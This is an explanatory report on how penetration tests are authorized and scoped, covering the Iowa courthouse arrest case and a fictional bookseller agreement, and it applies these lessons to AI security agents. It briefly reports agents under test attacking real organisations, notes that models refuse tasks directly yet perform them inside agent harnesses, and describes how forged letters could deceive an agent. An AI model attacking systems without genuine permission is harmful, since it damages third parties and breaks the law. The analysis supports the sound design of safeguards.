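# Penetration-testing authorization as a model for AI security agents

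## What is a penetration test, and why is permission put in writing?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Some organisations keep testers on staff, and many hire a specialist firm. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a guide for US federal agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes testers who mimic real attackers to find ways around a system's security features, often by launching real attacks on real systems and data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines penetration testing similarly. In *CHECK penetration testing*, which describes the NCSC's scheme for testing public bodies, testers try to breach some or all of a system's security using "the same tools and techniques as an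 adversary might".

Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the two sides set rules and goals and management records its approval, all before anyone touches a system. In discovery, the testers collect addresses, employee names and software versions, and compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses. A successful exploit rarely ends the test. It may give the tester higher privileges, or a place to install more tools and reach further machines, and then discovery starts again from the new position. A tester therefore often cannot know at the outset which machines will come within reach.

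A vulnerability scan stops much earlier than a penetration test. A scanning program sends probes to a system and infers from the replies that a known weakness may be present, but it doesn't exploit the weakness. The Government of British Columbia's *Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing* therefore treats scan results as suspicions that still need confirming, and Scarfone and colleagues warn of high false-positive rates. A penetration tester confirms a weakness by exploiting it, and looks for weaknesses that can be combined. If a scan reported that a web server runs an outdated program, a tester might break in through that program, find a password in a configuration file, and try the password on a neighboring server.

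In a red-team exercise, the attackers receive a goal, such as reaching a particular database, and can typically use any means to achieve it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring group, gives the examples of writing new exploits, deceiving staff and moving from machine to machine. Tests can also be covert, so the people under attack may believe that they face a criminal. Radack explains in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that upper management knows about a covert test and has agreed to it, even though the organisation's IT staff do not know.

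That permission is the only dependable difference between a tester and a criminal. Both send the same probes, run the same exploits and try the same stolen passwords, and a defender watching the network has no sure way to tell them apart. Scarfone and colleagues say the plan should list the testers' network addresses so that administrators can distinguish the test from a real attack. The British government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* suggests marking those addresses as trustworthy, unless the test is meant to measure how the defenders react. A test can also do the same damage as an attack, such as knocking a system out of service, and experienced testers can reduce that risk but never remove it.

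The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) makes it a crime to obtain information from most computers by intentionally accessing them without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorized. Neither offence requires intent to harm, so a tester cannot rely on good intentions. The Record reported that the policy consultant Jen Ellis called a 2026 proposal to reform the British Act "much narrower" than the protection for good-faith security work that researchers had hoped for.

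### The parties and their documents

Four parties matter in most tests. The client commissions the test and the tester carries it out. The system owner is whoever has the right to permit an attack on the system, and the hosting provider is the company whose equipment the system runs on. In the simplest case, the client is also the system owner and runs its own machines, so one signature is enough.

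Often the client cannot give all the permission a test needs. Suppose a retailer orders a test of its online shop, which runs on servers rented from a cloud company and sends customers to a payment processor's page to pay. The retailer can permit an attack on its own software but not on the processor's page, and the cloud company may have its own conditions. Scarfone and colleagues write that when a third party hosts part of a client's network, the third party usually has to consent in writing as well. They see a similar problem where several organisations share one machine. The testing firm DeepStrike likewise says that a contract cannot authorize tests of things the client neither owns nor controls.

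The paperwork usually comes to four documents, though the names vary.

| Document | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Master contract | Sets the general legal and commercial terms between the client and the testing firm |
| Statement of work | Orders one particular test under those terms, with its schedule, price and deliverables |
| Authorization letter | Gives the tester short, signed evidence of permission to show to anyone who asks |
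| Rules of engagement | Fix the conditions of the test: methods, hours, limits, contacts, and when to stop |

The sources reviewed here put the scope, meaning the list of systems that may and may not be tested, in different documents. Packt's *Statement of work*, a textbook sample, puts it in the statement of work. The security newsletter tl;dr sec includes out-of-scope systems among the things that rules of engagement can define, and adds that these rules may be part of the statement of work. Scarfone and colleagues put most of this information in an assessment plan. They describe rules of engagement as containing the same information and also permitting acts that the client's own policies normally forbid, such as attacks meant to compromise a system. Someone checking what a client agreed to may therefore have to read several documents together.

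These documents come out of several conversations. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide written by practitioners, says the scope meeting usually takes place after the client has signed the contract. That meeting covers only what to test, and the parties discuss costs and rules of engagement separately. If they need to discuss scope in any depth before the contract is signed, they should sign a non-disclosure agreement first. Scarfone and colleagues recommend bringing in lawyers for any intrusive test, and when an outside firm does the work, the legal departments on both sides may review the plan.

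Permission is put in writing partly because a tester can't show a phone call to a security guard or a police officer, and because two people may remember a call differently once something has broken. Scarfone and colleagues think that a written plan protects both sides. The client gets boundaries that lower the risk of an accident, and the testers get evidence that management understood and accepted what they were going to do. A tester who wants to depart from the plan needs specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or whoever is in command. The training company SANS offers its rules-of-engagement worksheet with the goal of keeping professional testers out of prison.

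Signed documents record permission but cannot create it, so they help only if the signatory had the authority to permit the test.

### The AI security agent

An AI security agent is a language model that can use tools to scan, probe and attack systems over many steps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on agents in cybersecurity and defines an agent as a system whose model plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adapts to the results.

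A language model on its own only produces text. A harness turns it into an agent. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and can record or block them (Shahriar and colleagues call it a scaffold). The model writes a request, such as one to run a port scanner against a certain address. The harness runs the scanner and returns the output as text, which the model uses to select its next step. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the harness stops it. The cycle closely resembles a human tester's loop between discovery and attack.

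Researchers have built many such systems for penetration testing. PentestGPT, one of those in the survey, maintains a tree of tasks so the model does not lose track of a long test. PentestAgent divides reconnaissance, search, planning and execution among several cooperating agents. Another system, cochise, can compromise accounts in Microsoft Active Directory, which many companies use to manage employee logins.

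Shahriar and colleagues sort agents into four levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent only makes recommendations. At the second, it assists a human who stays in charge. At the third, it carries out parts of the work but needs approval at critical points. At the fourth, it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The levels describe the authority designers give a system, and the same model can run at any of them. In the survey, offensive agents tend to have more autonomy than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval. This is awkward because offensive agents are the ones whose actions may be crimes without permission. The model also can't be relied on to refuse. Shahriar and colleagues found that a base model often refuses, when asked directly, a task that it will carry out inside an agent.

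The operator is the person or company that sets up and runs the agent, and the requester is whoever tells the agent that a test is authorized. In a small testing firm, one employee may be both. But if a company sells access to an agent over the internet, the company is the operator and any customer may be a requester, including one who is lying about who they are. The operator may then know no more about the client's permission than the agent does.

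### What the agent receives

A human tester joins an engagement after contracts and calls that may take weeks. An agent may receive only one sentence, such as "This is an authorized penetration test of Acme's website", and have no way to trace it to anyone at Acme.

A junior tester, like an AI agent, may get little more than a one-line instruction from a manager and a range of addresses to test. But the tester can trace that instruction back to the people who authorized it. The tester knows the manager, can ask to see the signed documents the firm will have on file, and can call a named contact at the client if something looks wrong.

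The sentence telling an AI agent that it has permission to test a system may be a fair summary of a reputable firm's complete paperwork. But someone with no paperwork can type the same words, and unless the operator has supplied other evidence, the model cannot tell the two cases apart. Refusing every such request would make an agent useless to honest testers, but an agent that accepted them all would attack anybody's systems for anyone who knew what to type. Even an honest sentence can give the agent too little detail to work from. This became clear in 2026, when agents under test attacked real organisations.

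Three things remain open after the agent has read it: who gave permission, for which systems, and for which acts.

The word "authorized" does not identify who gave permission. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act on a computer is authorized only if the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who is. Acme's head of security might qualify. A curious employee or a contractor whose work ended last year probably would not, though either could honestly believe that a test was welcome.

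An instruction to test "Acme's website" doesn't specify which machines the test covers. What visitors see as one site may include several servers, storage rented from a cloud company, and a login page that another firm runs for hundreds of customers. An agent that starts at the home page will find these one at a time, as human testers do, and will have to decide whether each one is part of the test without a list to check against.

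A "penetration test" can be anything from a few careful probes to an attack that takes the shop offline for an afternoon. In law, permission can cover some acts and not others. Under the British Act, consent must cover access "of the kind in question", and the American one also applies to people who may use a computer but obtain information from it that they have no right to. Suppose the agent finds Acme's customer database and guesses its password. It could report the weak password and stop, log in to prove that the password works, or copy some customer records as evidence. A human tester who was unsure which of these was allowed would check the rules of engagement or call the contact named in them.

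## What does a signed authorization letter prove?

Testers carry the authorization letter, which many call a "get out of jail free" letter. They usually show it to people who have never heard of the test, such as a guard, a police officer, or an administrator who has just noticed a stranger on the network.

### The parts of the letter

The letter identifies the testers, by name or by firm. A police officer can check a name against a driver's license, but over a network the testers have to be identified by the addresses they work from. NCC Group, a large testing firm, uses its *Example Authorisation Form* for clients in Asia and the Pacific. The firm lists its testers' addresses on the form and states that activity from any other address is not authorized NCC Group activity.

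The client then lists the systems or premises to test. NCC Group provides separate boxes for infrastructure, web applications, mobile apps and APIs. For a big job, the letter may instead refer to a separate scope list.

The letter is valid only for the dates it states. A letter for a test last March is no evidence of permission today, even if the client would renew it. Some clients also restrict the hours. TrustedSec's *Physical Security Assessment Documentation*, a set of templates that the testing firm released after police in Iowa arrested two testers in 2019, comes with advice to stay within any agreed hours.

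The letter also describes the permitted acts. Ezel's *Penetration Testing Authorization*, a vendor's template, has tick boxes for finding weaknesses, exploiting them within stated limits and keeping evidence for the report. For tests of buildings, TrustedSec suggests stating whether the testers may pick locks, cause damage or deceive staff.

The letter also lists contacts who can confirm the authorization to a stranger. CodeAnt AI's *Pentest Authorization Letter Template* asks for phone numbers of people who will answer at any hour during the test, and tells clients to try the numbers beforehand. Tests often run at night, when a switchboard is closed and an alarm brings the police.

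Last come the signatory's name, office, signature and the date. Of these, the office deserves the most attention.

### Who has the authority to sign

A department head is the person most likely to sign without authority. TrustedSec recommends that only an officer of the company sign, since directors and staff in IT or security may not have the authority to approve a physical test. CodeAnt AI considers an IT manager's signature legally insufficient for any penetration test. Practice has been looser. Tom McAndrew, chief executive of the testing firm Coalfire, said in 2020 that his firm would typically have accepted a request from a client's chief security officer as enough authorization to test certain network addresses.

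A tenant can approve tests of its own computers and perhaps its own rooms, but the lobby and the alarm may belong to the landlord, so TrustedSec wants the owner of a shared building to sign too. A parent company may own all of a subsidiary without running its servers or having signed the contracts for them. A reseller that puts its own brand on another firm's software usually has no right to let anyone attack that firm's machines.

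Testing firms deal with this partly by making the client answer for it. Ezel's template has the signatory declare that documented authority covers every target and activity, and it excludes anything without that authority. NCC Group makes the client responsible for obtaining permission from third parties. If such a declaration is false, the testing firm may have a claim against the client, so a careful signatory has a reason to check before signing. But the declaration can't bind an owner who never agreed. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard tells testers to confirm for themselves that the client owns each target, because an address on the list could belong to a hospital or a government agency. It also warns that the individual tester will ultimately have to answer for any laws broken.

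### The Iowa courthouse case

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings, as it had in 2015. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn did the work. The fullest account is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), which their lawyer filed in their later lawsuit. It gives only their side, though many of its details and times come from police body cameras.

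The rules of engagement listed the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel among the buildings the two men could try to enter, and allowed them to pick locks. The client did not want local police to know in advance. Three employees of the state court administration signed the authorization letter: Andrew Shirley, Mark Headlee and John Hoover. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), an official summary of a hearing on the affair, lists Headlee as director of information technology and Hoover as a manager in the same field. A sergeant who spoke to Shirley that night described him as the courts' chief security officer.

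Shortly after midnight on September 11, the testers found a courthouse door unlocked. They shut it, let it lock, and opened it again with a notched plastic cutting board. They then tried the alarm's default code and some easy guesses before it went off, according to *Physical penetration testers share their experience of 'a job gone wrong'* (Higgins, 2020). They kept looking for weaknesses while they waited for the police.

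At 12:41 they handed a deputy their driver's licenses and the letter. Wynn offered to show the officers the rules of engagement on his laptop, but nobody accepted. A sergeant called Shirley, who said he thought the letter covered the situation. At 12:53 the sergeant told his colleagues that the men were "good to go", and a minute later a deputy told the testers they could leave. They stayed to swap stories with the officers.

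Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. DeMercurio answered that the client had given them this address. Less than a minute into the conversation, Leonard asked another officer to take them into custody, and deputies arrested them at 1:04.

KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), citing an earlier Ars Technica article, reports that one contact on the letter did not answer the phone and another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The court filing mentions only Shirley's confirmation. Both accounts could be accurate if the officers called more than one person, in which case the answer they got depended on whom they reached.

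Leonard called Shirley himself at 1:46 and heard the same confirmation. He later testified that he had not believed Shirley. He said he accepted the story only between 7 and 8 a.m., when a court administrator he knew and trusted told him that the people named on the letter were state employees. DeMercurio and Wynn dispute this, pointing out that on the recordings Leonard never doubts who hired them and objects only that the state had no power over the building.

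The testers spent about 20 hours in jail. At the morning hearing, a magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known who hired them. The initial charges were third-degree burglary and possession of burglar's tools. The county reduced them to trespass in late October and dropped the case on January 30, 2020.

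#### The argument over permission

Nine days after the arrests, the Associated Press (2019) reported that the client, the state court administration, maintained it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not for "forced entry into a building". At the Senate hearing in October, judicial officials conceded that the contract permitted lockpicking but said they had expected no entry after business hours. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. One part of the rules of engagement limited testing to between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, while another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". DeMercurio and Wynn told Higgins that they had gone through the plans with the client in a two-hour call and now regretted not recording it.

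Leonard also thought the testers had forced doors open and subverted alarms, both of which the contract barred. Coalfire denied that they had tried to turn the alarm off. Readers of the contract might disagree about whether guessing at the alarm's code was a test of the alarm or an attempt to defeat it.

Even a perfectly drafted letter would not have settled whether the state could authorize the entry. The county owned the courthouse, the sheriff's office guarded it, and several county offices there had nothing to do with the courts. But the courts occupied part of the building rent-free, a judge chaired its security committee, and the Iowa Supreme Court had issued security orders covering every courthouse in the state. According to an October report by the Associated Press (2019), the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels investigated for the courts and found that the state appeared to have authority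 over security in the areas it oversaw, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but that its authority over the rest of the building was unclear. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that the investigators also could not say whether state officials could grant access after hours.

Coalfire might have foreseen this problem. Judicial officials told the Senate committee that someone had informed the firm in 2015 that the courts did not control the courthouses, though perhaps nobody repeated it in 2019. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity that when his firm did some of the work, it did not know that the state owned some things and the county others. In October 2019, Iowa's chief justice banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also required a lawyer to review all testing contracts and court administrators to consult local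 officials about testing.

The testers settled their lawsuit on January 21, 2026. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), put the sum at $600,000 in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, and Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported the same figure. The defendants paid in return for a release and the dismissal of the lawsuit, and the settlement did not decide whether the state could permit the entry. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) therefore claim too much in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* when they say that the settlement confirmed their work was authorized.

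### What the letter did that night

The letter worked mainly because it gave the police someone to call. Within about 15 minutes, a page of names and one phone call had satisfied the officers who answered the alarm. De Mercurio and Wynn say that a state trooper who found them in the judicial branch's own building a few days earlier also checked their authorization, and the test continued.

But a contact can confirm only what he knows. Shirley could vouch that the letter was real and that the state had hired the testers, though not that the county had consented. The testers would have needed a county official on the letter to answer Leonard's objection, but all three signatories worked for the state.

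The signatories' liability also did little to help the testers. The testers went to jail, and according to Diaz, the judicial branch could not be held to account in court because the legislature had given it immunity. A private client would have had more to lose from a false declaration. The threat of a lawsuit is useful before a test because it makes the signatory check the declaration, but after an arrest it offers the tester, at best, compensation years later.

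### A letter handed to an AI agent

Suppose someone asks an AI security agent to test Acme's website and attaches a signed letter as a PDF. The agent can check that today falls within the letter's dates, that the letter lists the website in the request, that the signatory has a suitable title, and that no part is missing. It can also compare the letter with the rules of engagement and report any contradictions. Checking the Iowa documents this way might have caught the conflicting hours and the odd fact that only state employees had signed for a county courthouse. A good agent would have asked about both before the test began.

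An agent can catch mistakes in an honest letter much more easily than it can catch a forgery. TrustedSec publishes its template for anyone to use, and a language model can fill it in within seconds. A forger can then paste in an image of an executive's signature from another document. The agent sees the text and the image, both of which can be produced without the executive's agreement. A forged letter may even be tidier than a real one, because the forger doesn't have to agree on details such as the testing hours with colleagues. Gaps and contradictions are therefore a good reason to stop, but their absence is only weak evidence that the letter is genuine.

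#### Calling back

The sergeant in Adel learned more by calling a contact, but he seems to have found the contact through the letter itself. If the letter had been fake, an accomplice could have answered and vouched for it. It is safer to call a number obtained independently of the letter, such as the organization's public switchboard. Leonard admitted in his deposition that his officers could have looked up whether the people named were state employees. Whatever his real reasons for the arrest, he says the confirmation that convinced him came from someone he knew before he saw the letter.

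An AI agent could do something similar if its harness let it send email or make calls. It could find a contact for Acme independently, describe the proposed test and wait for an answer. It could also ask the operator to have an employee do this. Either check can happen before the first probe, whereas the officers in Adel checked after the break-in.

Calling to confirm the letter can also fail. If the test is covert, the person who answers may know nothing about it, and asking widely could reveal it. A helpful employee may say yes without having the authority to approve the test. If the operator is lying, they can fake the whole exchange, because the agent's messages and the replies pass through software the operator controls.

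#### What a digital signature would add

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a picture of a handwritten one. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software condenses the document into a short string called a hash and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the document. If someone changes a date or adds one network address after signing, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

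A valid signature therefore shows that the document is unaltered and that someone with the private key signed it. An agent can check the signature with ordinary software, without judging whether the document looks authentic, but it also needs to know whose key it is. Anyone can generate a key pair and label it "Chief Information Officer, Acme", so the agent needs either Acme's public key from a source it already trusts or a certificate in which a trusted issuer vouches for the key holder's identity. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

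A notary who witnesses a signature on paper also confirms the signer's identity without confirming their authority. In its instructions for a notarized letter, USDA Rural Development, part of the US Department of Agriculture, tells organizations to choose a signatory who can make commitments on their behalf. The notary then confirms who that person is, but the organization is responsible for choosing the right person. Even a chief executive who can commit Acme to anything cannot consent for the separate firm that runs Acme's login page. A signed, machine-readable permission would have the same limit.

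If Shirley, Headlee and Hoover had signed their letter digitally with state-issued certificates, Leonard could have confirmed at one in the morning that three state employees had approved the test, but he would still have said that the building belonged to the county.

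## What do scope and rules-of-engagement documents settle?

Testers carry an authorization letter to show to strangers. For the work itself they rely on longer documents, such as the rules of engagement that Wynn had on his laptop in Iowa. These documents should specify what a tester does when something unexpected turns up.

### The NIST template

Scarfone and colleagues provide a template for rules of engagement in seven parts, though they leave organizations free to rearrange it.

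1. **Introduction.** This gives the purpose and boundaries of the test, its risks, and the assumptions that both sides are making.
2. **Logistics.** The client and the testers list everyone involved, the schedule and hours, the places the testers may work from, and their equipment and tools. They also agree on a way to tell the testers' machines from the client's.
3. **Communication.** Besides routine meetings, this part covers incidents. It should give the criteria for halting the test, the people to call, and the steps for letting the testers resume. It should also say what the testers must do if they damage the network or a real attacker strikes during the test.
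4. **Targets.** The client lists the systems that the testers may attack and, in an "exclude list", those they must leave alone. A payroll database might go on the second list because the client can't risk losing it.
5. **Execution.** This sets out permitted and forbidden activities. It covers whether testers may install, create, change or run files on the client's machines, and what happens to those files afterward. It also has rules for collecting, storing, sending and destroying data.
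6. **Reporting.** The two sides agree on what the reports will contain and how often the client will get them.
7. **Signatures.** At a minimum, the leader of the test team and a senior manager at the client sign.

Later government templates build on the NIST template. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires testers to follow it and get an official's approval before they start, according to its penetration test guidance (FedRAMP, 2022). The guidance also requires more precision: the test plan must give start and end times for each testing period and name a technical contact and a backup for every subsystem. The rules of engagement must summarize any agreements with third parties.

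The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, keeps its own template on an internal site, but its procedures are public. GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024) settles several matters that the NIST template leaves to the client. Testers may not delete or alter logs to hide their activity, or keep their access after the test window closes. GSA does not currently authorize denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users, and anyone who needs one must seek special approval. System owners must back up their systems before the test.

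The Penetration Testing Execution Standard offers advice and questionnaires instead of a form to sign. In one questionnaire, the client's administrators identify fragile systems and systems on their network that belong to someone else, and their answers can go straight into the exclusions. The standard is the most thorough of the four on emergency contacts. It recommends listing every tester and their manager, two technical contacts at the client, two more at each target organization if separate, and one senior manager at the client. Each person should provide two ways to be reached at any hour.

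#### Which versions are current

The NIST guide replaced a 2003 guide in 2008 and is still in use. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a template for agencies that buy security services, lists the NIST guide among the relevant standards.

FedRAMP is retiring its older guidance and, since June 24, 2026, has kept it online only for reference while moving to new rules (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) lists penetration testing as one of several techniques for finding weaknesses. Those rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. According to *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, by the consultancy Elevate, the new rules let the cloud company define the scope, and they replace the old document templates with machine-readable formats. Elevate describes these formats as a way to report evidence and results,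 so they would not specify what a tester is permitted to do.

GovRAMP, a program similar to FedRAMP for state and local governments, still uses the older approach. Its *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2026) includes a rules-of-engagement template much like FedRAMP's.

### The Alder Books agreement

Alder Books, a fictional bookseller, hires a firm to test its online shop. The two sides agree on these terms.

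| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Targets | shop.alder.example and the 16 addresses of 203.0.113.0/28 |
| Exclusions | The payment processor's systems, and anything not listed as a target |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. London time, on nights that begin Monday to Friday |
| Permitted methods | Scanning, guessing passwords, and exploiting weaknesses |
| Forbidden methods | Denial of service, and any change to customer records |
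| Source addresses | 192.0.2.10 and 192.0.2.11 |
| Data found | Testers prove access without opening or copying customer data |
| Contacts | Two people at Alder and two at the firm, all reachable by phone during testing hours |
| Stopping | All testing stops if a system fails or an intruder may be present, and resumes only with written approval from Alder's chief information officer |

The notation 203.0.113.0/28 covers the 16 internet addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.15, because it fixes the first 28 of an address's 32 bits and lets the last four vary. The next address, 203.0.113.16, could belong to someone else.

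The agreement also needs to define testing hours precisely. If it only said "weeknights", the testers and the client might disagree about whether testing is allowed at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The terms in the table count that hour as part of Friday night, so the testers may work then.

A real agreement would describe the methods in more detail. For password cracking, for instance, Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to specify whether testers will capture the passwords from the network or copy them from a machine. Alder's hosting company may also have to consent.

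The chief information officer signs for Alder, and the test begins on a Monday.

#### A new subdomain turns up

On Tuesday night, a tester searching public records finds the name stock.alder.example, which points to the address 198.51.100.40. Neither the name nor the address is on the list of targets. The tester records the discovery and leaves the machine alone.

The name ends in alder.example, so Alder presumably controls it. But a company can point one of its names at a server that another firm owns, and the tester can't tell from the name alone whether Alder has done so. Even if Alder owns the server, nobody has decided whether it can withstand an attack, backed it up, or warned the people who maintain it. Alder's signature covers only the systems that were on the list when the chief information officer signed it.

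Testers normally treat a newly discovered system as out of scope until the client adds it in writing. FedRAMP bars testing anything without explicitly documented permission. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Penetration Testing*, the standard terms of the testing firm Secure Cyber Defense, likewise excludes every system that the agreement does not list.

Some clients list a whole domain to avoid the delay. RMA Security's *Rules of Engagement Template* gives \*.client.com as a sample entry, where the asterisk stands for any name. If Alder had listed \*.alder.example, the new subdomain would have been in scope as soon as the tester found it. That would save time if Alder owned the server, but otherwise it would lead the testers to attack a server that Alder had no right to include.

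If stock.alder.example pointed to 203.0.113.9, the new site would be on a machine the testers may attack, because that address is on the list. But one server can host several websites and choose among them by the name in each request, and one of those sites could belong to another company. A careful tester would still ask before attacking the new site.

To add the subdomain, the tester reports it to a contact at Alder, who finds out who owns the server and who runs it. If Alder owns it, the two sides sign an amendment that lists the subdomain's name and address and any change to the price or schedule. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard calls for both the client and the firm to sign before any extra work starts. The testers and Alder's defenders then need the amended document. Scarfone and colleagues make outside testers responsible for keeping a signed copy of the plan with every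 update.

The contact may well say "go ahead" on the phone, but that is not enough unless the agreement lets the contact change the scope.

#### A page redirects to the payment processor

When a customer clicks "Pay", the shop's server redirects the customer's browser to a page at the payment processor. A scanning tool may follow the redirect and start attacking the processor, although no tester chose that target. The testers therefore set their tools not to follow the redirect.

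They can still test Alder's side of the payment. Suppose the processor sends the shop a message whenever a payment succeeds. A tester could forge that message to see whether the shop would ship a book nobody had paid for. The forged message goes only to shop.alder.example, which is in scope, and not to the processor. The tester should use a test account, because a false payment on a real customer's order would change that customer's record.

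An amendment could not lift this exclusion without the processor's consent. GSA likewise treats third-party connections as out of scope until the third party agrees.

#### A database of real customers opens

At 11 p.m. on Wednesday, a tester tries a default password on a database at 203.0.113.6, and it works. The address is on the list, and the rules allow testing at that hour and guessing passwords. The database contains the names, addresses and orders of real customers.

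The clause on data governs what the tester may do next, because the ban on changing customer records does not prevent copying them. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard says testers should not view or download some kinds of information, even when gaining access to it is a goal of the test. They can prove access with a screenshot of the database's structure and its file permissions. Alder's tester does much the same, capturing the list of tables and the account's permissions, then disconnecting without opening any customer records.

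The tester then phones Alder, because anyone who tries the default password can get in and the final report may be weeks away. Scarfone and colleagues say testers should report critical weaknesses immediately, and FedRAMP requires a clause to that effect in the rules of engagement.

Whether Alder should fix the problem that night is less obvious. At GSA, the owner of a system agrees not to modify it before the assessment ends unless the test team approves. A system that changes halfway through is harder to test, so the rule makes sense for minor flaws, but the testers should at once approve a fix for an exposed customer database.

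Alder could have avoided exposing real customers by asking the firm to test a copy of the shop filled with invented customers. Scarfone and colleagues suggest considering this whenever a test could reveal sensitive personal information. They also warn that copies usually differ from the live system, so testers may miss weaknesses. If Alder's staff had set a proper password on the copy, the firm would have missed this weakness. FedRAMP generally requires testing the live system for the same reason.

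#### Signs of an earlier intruder appear

On Thursday night, a tester finds a small script on the shop's web server. Anyone who knows the script's address can use it to run commands on the machine. The file is dated three months before the test began.

The tester checks the firm's records in case a colleague put the script there, then stops work and phones Alder. A phone call is safer than an email, which an intruder with access to Alder's mail could read. The tester should not delete the script, because investigators will need it, or use it to get in, because the tester's traces would then mix with the intruder's.

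The guides differ on how much of a test should stop when testers find an incident. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers leave the affected systems alone while the client responds, but say that work on other systems can often continue. GSA requires testers to stop all testing when they find a reportable incident. They may resume only after the client has resolved it and the system's owner and two security officers have approved.

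Alder chose to stop all testing because it has only a few machines, and an intruder who controlled the web server may have reached the others. A large company with separate networks might lose more by halting weeks of unrelated work. Either choice can be reasonable, but the two sides should decide beforehand. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state whether testing stops, when it can restart and who can authorize the restart. Otherwise, a tester and an administrator would have to negotiate these points during a break-in.

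Alder may also need to stop the test. If the shop stops responding at 1 a.m., Alder's staff have to reach the testers quickly, so the contact list includes people at the firm.

### Telling the test from a real attack

Suppose Alder's defenders see hundreds of failed logins at 1:12 a.m. They first compare the source with the two addresses in the agreement. If the logins came from 192.0.2.10, the testers are the likely cause, and the firm can check its activity log to confirm it. Scarfone and colleagues want each entry in a manual log to give the date and time, the tester's name, the machine used, the target, the tool and the command. If the firm has no entry for 1:12, Alder should treat the logins as a real attack. The firm can also use the log to show that the testers weren't responsible if the shop fails that night for some other reason.

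The client may also have to change its defenses to let the test proceed. If a firewall blocks the testers after five minutes, they can no longer test the systems behind it. GSA has system owners let the testers' network connection through. Scarfone and colleagues also allow the client to have its monitoring tools ignore traffic from the testers' addresses where this suits the goals of the test. The risk is that the tools would also ignore an intruder who had taken over a tester's machine. Alder would do better to have its tools label the firm's traffic and keep recording it.

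Covert tests are harder to manage because the testers may use an internet connection that nobody can trace to their firm. According to Radack, some organizations appoint a trusted third party to check whether an attack is real before the defenders respond. Scarfone and colleagues add that the plan should specify what happens when staff detect and report the test, mainly so that nobody reports it to outside bodies as a breach.

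### Which clauses a machine could apply

A program could apply some of Alder's terms without judgment. Before each connection, it could check that the target's address is between 203.0.113.0 and 203.0.113.15 and that the time in London is between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. on a permitted night. It could also ensure that all traffic leaves from one of the two agreed source addresses.

The exclusion of "the payment processor's systems" describes the systems without listing them, so someone has to find out which names and addresses the processor uses before a program can block them. The general exclusion of anything not listed is easier to apply because the program needs only the list of targets.

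Some clauses set a limit without giving a number. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from Praetorian, another testing firm, includes clauses with and without numbers. When testers try common passwords across many accounts, it allows at most one attempt per account per hour, which a simple counter could enforce. It also allows "low-volume" port scanning, a term that an experienced tester would probably interpret sensibly but a program could not apply until someone chose a number.

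The ban on denial of service is harder to enforce because it forbids a result. A program can block flooding tools and limit requests per second, but an ordinary scan may still crash an old server. A tester who knows the server is fragile would scan it more slowly or leave it out.

Alder's ban on changing customer records has a similar problem. A program could refuse obvious commands to edit or delete a record, but the shop's own software may change one in response to a harmless-looking request. Even logging in to a customer's account might update the last-login date, which the rule, read literally, forbids. Most testers would guess that Alder meant orders and addresses, and a careful tester would ask Alder to confirm.

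Deciding when to stop also takes judgment. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to define an incident and explain how to recognize one, which helps. But the suspicious script on Alder's server might be a maintenance tool that an administrator forgot about, so the tester has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to halt the test.

Better drafting would remove some of these problems. Scarfone and colleagues say prohibitions should leave no room for interpretation, but they still expect questions about scope and tell testers to discuss them with the client's contact. The human practice therefore depends on testers who notice that a rule is unclear and are willing to ask. Testers also have personal reasons to be careful. Under HackerOne's *Pentest Rules of Engagement*, which govern testers on that company's platform, a tester can immediately lose their place for a violation. An AI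 agent has no job to lose, so its operator would have to find another way to make it stop and ask.

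## When must a cloud or hosting provider agree, and when is permission published in advance?

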